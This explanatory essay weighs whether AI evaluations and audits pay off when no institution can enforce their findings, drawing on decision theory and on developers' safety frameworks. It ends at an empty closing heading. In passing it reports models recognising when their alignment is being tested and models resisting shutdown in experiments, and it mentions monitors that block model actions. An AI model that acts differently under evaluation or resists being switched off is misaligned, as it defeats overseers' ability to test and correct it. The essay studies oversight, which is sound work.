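# Whether informing AI decision-makers pays off without institutions able to act

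## What is the disagreement about?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. Some of it produces techniques for building safer systems, and some produces information, such as what a system can do, how fast systems are improving, or what went wrong in an accident. The disagreement is about whether this information is worth producing when the people who receive it may be unable to stop or restrict anything.

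Suppose a company has trained a new AI model and lets an outside team test it before release. During the test, the model breaks into a replica of a hospital's computer network from start to finish without human help. The company's managers read the team's report and could hold the model back, but they expect a rival to release something similar within weeks. The testers can only advise a delay. A government ministry official also gets a copy, but finds that no law lets her intervene. If the managers then release the model on the planned date, real hospitals are no safer than if nobody had run the test, even though it was accurate and the right people read the report.

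Critics of this kind of work think the case is typical and the effort should have gone elsewhere. Its defenders reply that the official eventually gets her law because of reports like this one.

### Two kinds of research

Direct safety research produces techniques that make AI systems safer. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a written list of principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says both techniques might already be largely sufficient if making AI safe turns out to be easy.

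Decision-support research instead produces information for people who are making decisions about AI. It includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as the hospital test. It also includes forecasts, audits, incident investigations and risk reports. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes a chart of the length of task that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same task. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, gave a reason for such work on a podcast, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. She does not think the world has a good understanding of what is happening with AI, and she thinks it should.

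A second example comes from METR's *Notes* (2026), where Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 evaluations of alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and 36 evaluations of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. This finding doesn't make any model safer, but people about to rely on a good alignment score can learn from it that the model may have known its alignment was being tested.

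One organisation can do both kinds of work. In the same *Notes*, Reilly Haskins and colleagues at METR set out what would have to be true for their monitor to be effective. The monitor, a program that checks a model's actions one at a time during a test and can block them, is a safety technique. In 2023 Anthropic made much the same distinction within its own research, between better techniques for making systems safer and better ways of identifying how safe or unsafe they are.

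Neither kind of research includes holding back. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats it separately in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He lists three "security factors": safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how risky a given development is) and capability restraint (the ability to steer and restrain development when safety requires it). On this scheme, a developer that cannot restrain itself will go into danger knowingly even if it measures risk well, and one that measures risk badly will not know when to use the restraint it has. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith writes that most of his series had dealt with safety progress and, to a lesser extent, risk evaluation, before he turned to restraint.

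### The power to act

The power to act is an actor's practical ability to pause, attach conditions to or redirect the training, internal use or release of an AI system. A regulator with a statute but no staff who can read a test report has little of this power, while a chief executive may have a great deal even if no law requires them to act.

Pausing means stopping training or withholding a release for a time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes how Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy tied defined levels of capability to required protections and included a commitment to pause under stated conditions. Such promises are called if-then commitments.

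Attaching a condition means letting the system go ahead with restrictions. In the hospital case, the company might release a version that refuses requests to attack networks, and give the full version only to security teams it has vetted. Conditions can also limit what a system can access. A developer could let a model answer questions but deny it internet access or the ability to run software, so that it has fewer ways to use a dangerous skill.

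Redirecting means changing what the developer is working on. The managers might remove the exercises that taught the model to break into networks and train it again. On a far larger scale, Anthropic suggested in its 2023 statement that if safety turns out to be close to unsolvable, the right course could be to move collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

A reader of the hospital report could therefore make good use of it without cancelling the model. This means more people might count as having power, which makes it harder to claim that nobody does. But someone still has to be able to impose the filter or order the retraining, and bear the cost.

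### The strong and weak forms of the dependency claim

In its strong form, the dependency claim is that decision-support research has no value unless some actor has the power to act on it. In its weak form, the claim is that the less power anyone has to act on a finding, the less the finding is worth.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and deception, has openly stated something close to the strong form. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) sets out the steps by which its work is supposed to reduce risk, and lists what has to hold for them to work. Two of these assumptions are that regulations demand external, independent audits, and that they demand specific actions when an evaluation gives cause for concern. The document concludes that "there is not much point in doing audits" if auditors' recommendations lead to no intervention that improves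 safety.

Apollo argues that as AI systems grow more capable, they become both riskier and more profitable to release. It thought goodwill between developers and auditors was widespread in 2023, but these incentives strain it most when the findings are most serious. Developers that pick their own auditors will also tend to favour cheap and lenient ones. Apollo noted that auditors could at the time give only non-binding advice, and the developer decided whether to take it. In the long run, it wanted regulators to be able to enforce safety standards based on auditors' findings.

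Critics accept Apollo's account of how evaluations help, but say the regulations it assumed do not exist. They conclude that evaluations do little good and that the people who run them should campaign for such regulations instead. This argument relies on the strong form, and it is appealing because a single fact seems to settle the matter. Someone who accepts the weak form still has to estimate how much power institutions have to act, and then compare a year of evaluations with a year spent on something else.

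But "no actor" in the strong form can mean several things. The managers in the hospital case were free to delay the release but believed they couldn't. Observers will disagree about whether the managers lacked power or had it and didn't use it. The meaning also depends on the time frame, because a finding that nobody can act on this year may reach somebody who can act on it in three years, if it isn't out of date by then.

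The disagreement depends a lot on who counts as an actor, as Apollo's own list of benefits shows. One benefit is that evaluations could turn alignment from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. Without good tests, a developer might learn that a safety technique has failed only after releasing the model, perhaps with disastrous results. Good tests could let its researchers find the failure during training, change the technique and try again. The developer's own safety team would use that information, so no regulator has to do anything, but someone inside the company has to be willing to spend time and computing power on another attempt. This benefit therefore fits the dependency claim, though the power to act lies inside the company, where critics tend not to look for it. The same goes for Apollo's suggestion that a developer that expects an audit, and fears the consequences of failing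 it, will behave more carefully beforehand.

Apollo warned that audits could even do net harm by creating false confidence, and that a developer might deliberately use them as a fig leaf. If the hospital test had found nothing, the company could have advertised that result, even though behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. A reader with no power to act cannot correct that misuse either.

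### The claim that evidence builds the power

Those who disagree say that evidence can come before an actor has the power to use it, because evidence is part of what gives actors power.

Anthropic published a version of this idea in March 2023. It described three broad possibilities: making advanced AI safe could be easy, take a large scientific effort, or be essentially impossible. In the last case, Anthropic saw its role as providing as much evidence as possible that safety techniques could not prevent catastrophe, and sounding the alarm so that "the world's institutions" could direct collective effort towards preventing the development of dangerous AI. Failure in direct safety research would be a warning sign, and better measurement would let the company demonstrate the danger to others. Anthropic added that the signs of this last case might be sudden and hard to spot.

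The plan depends heavily on two parties. The laboratory must be willing to announce that its own product line should stop, and institutions must be able to act on the announcement. Events in September 2026 bear on the laboratory's willingness. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon also alleged that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press while voicing fear in private. Individual researchers raised the alarm in this case, and if Coxon is right about the executives, a company's official warnings may understate what its staff believe.

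Apollo Research, which called audits nearly pointless without action, described a more gradual route to action in the same document. An evaluation might show that a system hacks better than any human, or that it can manipulate its users out of substantial sums of money. Such demonstrations could convince developers, policymakers and the public that the problem is serious, and some of them might then propose mandatory safety measures or a general slowdown. Auditors could also help draft the rules, since a legislature can't require a test that doesn't exist. Apollo expected that a pool of competent auditors would let regulators design rules and introduce them quickly.

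These two parts of Apollo's account are compatible. The benefit comes when somebody intervenes, and the power to intervene can be established after the test, as long as it exists by the time the intervention is due.

METR's theory of change focuses more on the future. In 2026, Barnes described its general aim as keeping the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe. METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous present and near-future systems are, and it aims to be neutral, even dull, and to explain rather than persuade. Barnes gave some ways this might pay off. Political willingness to act may at some point be much higher than it is now, and METR could then help make the response better informed. Its reviewers may find flaws in a company's safety measures that the company has missed. And when an AI system does something alarming, METR's involvement makes it more likely that the public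 hears about it and that somebody analyses it well. Barnes thought these aims had stayed fairly constant since METR began, though she acknowledged that she might once have put more weight on conditional promises by developers.

Only the hope that political will emerges depends on power that does not yet exist. Without that political will, METR loses a large part of its expected value. Its reviews of safety measures would still have value, since they require a developer that listens but no government.

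However, METR depends on developers to learn anything. Barnes describes part of its role as independently assessing developers' arguments that their models are safe, and says it has not accepted payment from them for running evaluations. But in an older exchange about METR's role, she wrote that outside evaluation was limited more by developers' willingness to share access and information than by METR's own capacity. She also said that METR had published a clarification to dispel the belief that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if anything very concerning were going on. In her interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she worried about the gap between the systems developers hold internally and those that anyone has meaningfully overseen. Some power to act is therefore needed before there are any findings to act on, because someone must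 be able to give outside evaluators access.

### Where the two sides agree

Defenders of decision-support research accept that information must eventually reach someone who can act on it. Apollo Research lists this among its assumptions, and has also written that evaluations alone are insufficient to assure the safety of an AI system. METR hopes to shape a later political response, which depends on someone responding.

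Critics agree that information can be useful to people who lack power today. Those who would rather campaign spend their time telling lawmakers about the danger, and some cite experimental results, such as tests in which models resisted being switched off. They argue that carefully neutral test reports are a poor way to change a lawmaker's mind, and that writing them occupies people who could be making the case directly.

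The remaining dispute is about whether evidence can produce new power to act, and whether it can do so before the systems it describes are in use or out of date. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, shares at least the critics' worry about speed. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

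## What is information worth if nobody can act on it?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a standard way to value information. *The Value of Information in War*, a 2023 blog post, credits it to Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who set it out in 1966, and explains it with an example about an umbrella. A person in a $500 suit faces a 10% chance of heavy rain, so going out without an umbrella means an expected loss of $50. An umbrella costs $20, so without a forecast it makes sense to buy one. With a perfect forecast, the person would buy one only if rain was coming, which costs $2 on average, so the forecast is worth $18. If all the shops are shut, the person can't use the forecast to decide whether to buy an umbrella, but could still use it to save the suit if they have something else to wear.

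Critics of decision-support research argue that the shops are shut. Much then depends on whether anyone has another suit.

### How decision theory values a finding

The mathematics is slightly older than Howard's work. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed it for business decisions such as whether to accept a delivery of parts that may be defective. They start from the choice a decision-maker would make on present knowledge. For each result a test could give, they work out how much the decision-maker would gain by switching to whatever then looks best. The value of information is the average of those gains, weighted by how likely each result is. In simplified notation:

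V = Σ P(z) × [ U(a(z), z) − U(a₀, z) ]

- V is the value of the information, before subtracting what the test costs.
- z is a possible result of the test, and Σ adds up the terms for all possible results.
- P(z) is the chance of that result, as judged before the test.
- a₀ is the choice the decision-maker would make without the test.
- a(z) is the best available choice after seeing result z.
- U(a, z) is the expected payoff of choice a, using the probabilities that hold after result z.

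When a result does not change the choice, a(z) equals a₀ and the bracket is zero. A test therefore has value only if at least one possible result would change the choice.

The formula assumes that the decision-maker can carry out any choice on the list. If release is the only choice they have the power to carry out, every test result leads to release, and V is zero however accurate the test is. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves the equivalent for a firm that evaluates an AI agent it has already put to work. If the firm can't adjust its repairs to the results, the evaluation is worth nothing, and the firm loses whatever it spent on it.

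### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI system has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth +100 if safe and −1,000 if dangerous. Withholding it is worth 0, assuming no rival releases a comparable system instead. Releasing it without testing is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 on average, so a developer that knew nothing more would release it.

A test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. For 1,000 systems of this kind, the results would be:

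| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If the developer withholds every flagged system and releases the rest, it gains 855 × 100 and loses 10 × 1,000. That comes to 75,500, or 75.5 per system, so the test is worth 75.5 − 45 = 30.5.

All of this value comes from the flagged systems. About 30% of them are dangerous, and release stops being worthwhile once the chance of danger passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. A weaker test that could never raise the estimated chance of danger above 8% would be worth nothing here, even to a developer completely free to act.

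Let q be the probability that someone can enforce a decision to withhold a flagged system. With probability 1 − q, the system is released anyway, as it would have been without the test. The test is therefore worth 30.5q, which is 0 at q = 0 and 3.05 at q = 0.1.

Doubling q from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the value to 6.1. Keeping q at 0.1 and replacing the test with a perfect one, which would be worth 50 if enforcement were certain, raises it only to 5. When q is this low, someone who could do either for the same cost should work on enforcement, as the critics say. The advantage of working on enforcement shrinks as q grows, because a perfect test adds 19.5q, while raising q by another 0.1 always adds 3.05 to the value of the existing test. Above a q of about 0.16, improving the test adds more.

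Few people would claim that q is exactly zero. But tests take money and researchers' time, and Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract that cost to get the net gain. If this test costs the equivalent of 2, it is a net loss whenever q is below about 0.07. Critics therefore only have to show that the chance of anyone being able to stop a release is small.

A single q also doesn't show which flagged systems are withheld. Apollo Research worried that commercial incentives would weigh most heavily against action when findings were most serious. In the example, withholding the dangerous flagged systems saves 40 per system tested, and withholding the safe ones loses 9.5. Suppose someone can withhold half of the safe flagged systems, because little money depends on them, but only a tenth of the dangerous ones. The test is then worth 4 − 4.75 = −0.75. Although 38% of flagged systems are withheld, the outcome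 is slightly worse than releasing every system untested.

### Paying for evidence or for compliance

Health economists have long faced a version of this problem. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) issued guidance on which treatments were worth their cost, but Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher noted in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information* (2008) that it "has no power to enforce adherence to guidance". Standard analyses assumed that doctors would follow the findings. Fenwick and colleagues instead calculated two maximum values for each treatment: the value of perfect evidence if everyone acted on it, and the value of perfect compliance with existing evidence.

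| Treatment | Patients treated as the evidence recommended | Value of perfect evidence | Value of perfect compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlistat, for obesity | 50% | £2.0 million | £6.8 million |
| Zanamivir, for influenza | 0.3% | £5.6 million | £6.6 million |
| Leaving healthy wisdom teeth in place | 20% | £0 | £5.7 million |

Evidence had settled the case against removing healthy wisdom teeth, but an estimated 80% of the patients concerned still had them removed. All the remaining value lay in changing what dentists did, and none in more research. Almost no eligible patients received zanamivir, yet better evidence was still worth nearly as much as better compliance because the drug's benefits were uncertain. These figures come from simplified models that Fenwick and colleagues built to demonstrate the method. They also measure the share of patients who get a treatment, not the chance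 that someone can enforce a warning.

The same split applies to the invented AI system. At a 5% chance of danger, the power to withhold is worth nothing without a test, because the best untested choice is to release. At a 20% chance, releasing untested systems loses 120 on average. Anyone able to withhold them would avoid that loss even without a test, and a test would add another 32 by identifying systems safe enough to release. Critics who think the danger is already plain are, like the wisdom teeth researchers, right to work on power first. People who put the danger at 5% need the test before the power is any use to them, so the argument about institutions is partly about how dangerous the systems are.

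More power to act doesn't always make evidence more valuable. Zhang and Esposito point out that a firm able to repair every fault at no cost would repair them all, and wouldn't need an evaluation to decide where to start. Findings are worth more when the firm can repair only some faults. They suggest checking whether findings pile up waiting for someone to act. If they do, the capacity to act is scarce, and if people act on findings as they arrive, information is scarce.

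The company Zhang and Esposito studied uses an AI agent to interview job candidates. Its reviewers scored recordings in 14 batches, about two weeks apart, while the company made three updates that could change the live agent's behaviour. One update can address several findings, so having fewer updates than batches doesn't prove that findings were waiting to be acted on. The two propositions about repair are also theoretical, and Zhang and Esposito did not estimate them from the company's data.

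### Evidence that changes q

Defenders of decision-support research argue that q can change. Suppose that publishing the test result persuades a legislature to give a regulator new powers, and q rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Each later comparable test is then worth 9.15 instead of 3.05. The gain of 6.1 is twice the direct value of the original test, and it recurs with each later test. Even if the original test has no direct value because q is zero today, publishing it could raise q to 0.2, making each later test worth 6.1 instead of nothing.

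These gains have to be multiplied by the probability that publication produces them. If publication has a one in ten chance of raising q from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected gain is 0.61 per later test, and five later tests match the direct value.

Evidence can also lower q, since the false confidence that Apollo Research warned about could lead lawmakers to think there is nothing to regulate. If false reassurance halves q from 0.1 to 0.05, each later test loses about 1.5 in value, and the losses over two later decisions cancel the direct value.

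Fenwick and colleagues allow for both effects by calculating the "realizable" value of research, which is its value without any separate effort to change behaviour. This is zero if findings don't affect practice and negative if they make it worse. For example, a trial showing that a treatment works may increase its use even though other treatments would do more good for the money.

Grimm, Dixon and Stevens (2015), in *Assessing the expected value of research*, applied the idea to a new screening test for premature birth. Adding the research's effect on uptake to its effect on uncertainty made its expected value "much larger". The study covered one anonymised case, and experts estimated uptake before and after the research. Heggie, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, reviewed 42 studies and noted that the method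 may overstate a trial's value because it counts the reduction in uncertainty for all patients, including those who would never receive the technology.

Fenwick and colleagues also warn that research is not necessarily a cost-effective way to change what doctors do. The same concern applies to AI evaluations, because even if publishing a result raises q, campaigning or helping to draft a law might raise it more for the same money. The arithmetic cannot show which would raise it more, and only the historical record can show whether evidence about AI has raised q before.

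### Other readers and other decisions

The example involves one decision at one moment, but people facing different decisions can read the same report. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a physicist and an engineer looking at the same uncertain measurement. The physicist wants to know whether to improve the data before using it, while the engineer wants to know how much safety margin to build into a machine. Raiffa and Schlaifer also count choosing between accepting a theory and doing more research as a decision.

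Several groups might be able to hold back a release. Employees could refuse to work on it, a board could overrule the chief executive, an insurer could decline to cover it, a regulator could forbid it, and a foreign government could close an important market. If each of the five had only a 5% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, q would be about 0.23 and the test would be worth 6.9. With only one group, it would be worth 1.5. But independence is a generous assumption. If all five hesitate for the same reason, such as fear of a rival, informing all of them may be worth little more than informing one.

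Customers can use the report even if they have no influence over the release. Suppose a hospital would gain 20 from using a safe system and lose 1,000 from using a dangerous one. It should buy only if the chance of danger is below about 2%, so it declines at 5%. If the test clears the system, the chance of danger falls to about 1.2% and the hospital buys. The test is worth 7.1 to this hospital even when q is zero. But declining to buy protects only that hospital, and only from harm caused by its own use of the system. If criminals use the system to attack hospital networks, hospitals that didn't buy it are exposed too.

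A report that serves all these readers has to contain more than a verdict. The developer in the example can tolerate a 9% chance of danger and the hospital only 2%, so they can't both decide what to do from the words "low risk". Raiffa and Schlaifer thought it intolerable for a report to leave readers unable to recover the results they need for their own calculations.

Evidence can also stay useful until someone is able to act on it, though some of it goes out of date quickly. In the job interview study, the agent's reliability drifted even between recorded updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old score was as large as the biggest change they had seen from an update, though they call this estimate imprecise. A score for a particular frontier model may not stay useful for long after that model is replaced, but a new test method, or a finding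 about how models behave during tests, may apply to several later models.

Timing also matters for enforcement. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes slow, low and delayed uptake of medical treatments, which a single q combines. A regulator that is certain to act, but only a month after release, may achieve little if people have already copied the system. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, gives a theorem that it is strictly better to postpone a decision until free evidence arrives if that evidence might change the decision. The theorem applies only when waiting has no downside, and developers in a race would deny that this is true for them.

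Many findings change what developers work on rather than what they release. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of an evaluation showing that a coding agent is poor at a particular debugging task. Developers can use the result to find and fix the weakness, even if it isn't serious enough to delay a launch. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an invented company, RobotCorp, whose head of product development must decide whether to keep paying for safety controls and the evidence needed to justify deployment later. The head of product development can restart the safety work if halting it proves to be a mistake.

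### Which form of the dependency claim survives?

Decision theory supports the principle that evidence is worthless if it could not change anybody's choice, now or later. This principle is broader than the dependency claim, whose strong form counts only the choices of people with the power to act. The strong form is false as stated, because the hospital gains from the test even when nobody has that power. A version limited to people who hold the power today is also false, because evidence may create new power or still be useful when somebody acquires it.

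The weak form still holds for harms that can be prevented only by withholding or restricting a system. For those harms, if enforcement is equally likely for safe and dangerous systems, the direct value of a test is proportional to q, so the test is worth less than it costs if q is small enough. Critics who say that evaluations aren't worth running therefore need to estimate q. Those who defend evaluations by appealing to future power to act need to estimate how much publication will raise q.

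## What became of promises to stop if tests found danger?

A developer can try to raise q, the chance that someone enforces a warning, by promising before a test what it will do if the result is bad. From 2023 onwards, a dozen AI companies published such promises. These were voluntary, so what happened to them shows how much a promise can raise q without outside enforcement.

### How an if-then commitment works

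METR proposed such promises in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and joined Anthropic in January 2025, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His worked example has five steps:

1. The developer names a threat. In the example, an AI model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make them.
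2. The developer sets a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model crosses it if its advice would give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
3. The developer tests its models to see how close they are to the threshold.
4. If a model crosses the threshold, two protections must be in place. Determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse.
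5. If the developer can't provide these protections, it must not release or even store the model until it can. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once tests gave warning.

People who expect dangerous models soon can support the same commitment as people who think such models are decades away, because it would require protections when those models arrive and little more than testing until then.

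The third step is hard because the most direct test would ask novices to build and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, which is out of the question. Karnofsky listed substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. In another, a human expert plays the part of the AI in an online chat, and researchers note where the novices need help. The most common tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky suggested that developers leave a buffer by adding protections while a model still seems to be short of the threshold.

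METR's proposal also contained an escape clause, which would release a developer from its commitment if less careful rivals were about to overtake it. The developer would first have to exhaust its other options, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's primer suggested a looser clause, under which a developer could stop complying once a noncompliant rival came close to building more capable models. Under METR's version, a test result would be of some use even if the developer carried on, because the developer would have to disclose the danger.

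### What twelve developers promised

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. According to Karnofsky's primer, OpenAI's early framework allowed it to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower once protections were in place, and to continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. Google DeepMind would decide case by case which protections a dangerous capability required. At a government summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to publish frameworks. Twelve did, but six others, including Mistral AI, did not.

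Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what the twelve documents commit the companies to. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. "We may" earns less than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. The results in the 2026 revision of the study are:

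| Developer | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

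The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the older industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The scores also measure documents rather than conduct, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

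Most of the twelve companies describe a procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, and ten scored at least 50% on this. They are much weaker on who could overrule that decision. OpenAI's leadership is "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", although its board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing or would pause "as appropriate". None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

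Stelling and colleagues also found that some promises got weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models. Several companies measure risk this way, so if one lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules.

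Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to letting outsiders hold them to account. A customer or official who reads "as appropriate" in a framework can't predict what the company will do after a bad test result, or judge later whether it broke its promise.

### Anthropic's promise and its first real test

Anthropic's original policy was much firmer than most. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of protections required for models of a given capability. If the company could build more capable models before it could provide the protections they required, it would pause training or delay release. Competition could justify an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

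Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. The second version, from October 2024, extended it to careless rivals as well as malicious ones. Anthropic might now lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

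Anthropic could also change the policy itself, without the agreement of any regulator or other developer. Under the procedure quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up alongside its board.

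The promise was first seriously tested in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed Anthropic to release a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed them if the ASL-3 protections were in place. These protections are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

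Anthropic did this because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still hadn't shown that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) described this gap as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that it was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

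The commitment nonetheless led Anthropic to act on inconclusive evidence and accept the downsides, which suggests that test results can change what a company does even without a regulator. The evidence had much less effect outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act too, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its argument.

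Another part of the policy was less successful. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its tests for the next level, ASL-4, before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 protections. When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, a freelance journalist's article, *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, argued that the company might have abandoned this promise. Anthropic's version history page did not highlight the change, but it linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed it.

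### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its implied promise to pause unilaterally. It gave three reasons that it said worked in combination: its tests had left the level of risk ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. As an example of the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

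The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 protections it already has. Its recommendations for the industry are more ambitious. For instance, at certain capability thresholds, a developer should be able to make a strong case that its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will try to advance these recommendations, but does not promise to follow them if others don't.

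Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to publishing two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the coming months and years, such as an automated way of finding flaws in Anthropic's systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain its decisions to go ahead. They also cover some models it uses only internally. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on how little Anthropic adds to the risk rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

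Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has changed. Under the old policy, the company started from strong protections and could weaken them if competitors had none. Under the new one, it starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also replaced a threshold. Previously, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry provide a written argument that the risks are under control.

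### When a duty to act distorts the evidence

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, and one of his arguments for it applies beyond Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced the company to adopt extremely burdensome protections or stop, which gave it a reason not to make the declaration. Its staff would also have faced constant pressure to argue that a model was below the threshold or that the existing protections were sufficient. Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest because Anthropic no longer has to impose such heavy consequences on itself for an unwelcome conclusion.

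The calculations with q left this problem out because they assumed that the test was equally accurate however much the developer stood to lose from a warning. The invented test was worth 30.5 when the developer withheld every flagged system. If a developer always withholds a system it has declared dangerous, but fears the loss so much that it explains away a random half of the test's warnings, the test is worth 15.25. For a second developer that admits every warning but acts on only 60% of them, the test is worth 18.3. Strengthening the duty to act can therefore reduce the value of a test if it makes the developer interpret the results less honestly.

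This argument is strongest when the company that stands to lose from stopping also interprets the test. Another remedy is to keep the duty to stop but let somebody else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 does this only to a small extent. It requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic judges both that the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and that the published report is significantly redacted. The company was already running trial reviews and said it wanted to do more. Karnofsky worried that a firm commitment might leave Anthropic with no suitable reviewer.

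Karnofsky wasn't a neutral witness to these incentives, since he had been pushing for the change for about a year. A duty to act also doesn't always make a company deny the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections when it could have insisted that nobody had proved a risk. Karnofsky attributes this to the protections being ambitious but achievable. The next levels were generally understood to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protections in time without a pause that could last for years, or restrictions with much the same effect.

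### What the promise did achieve

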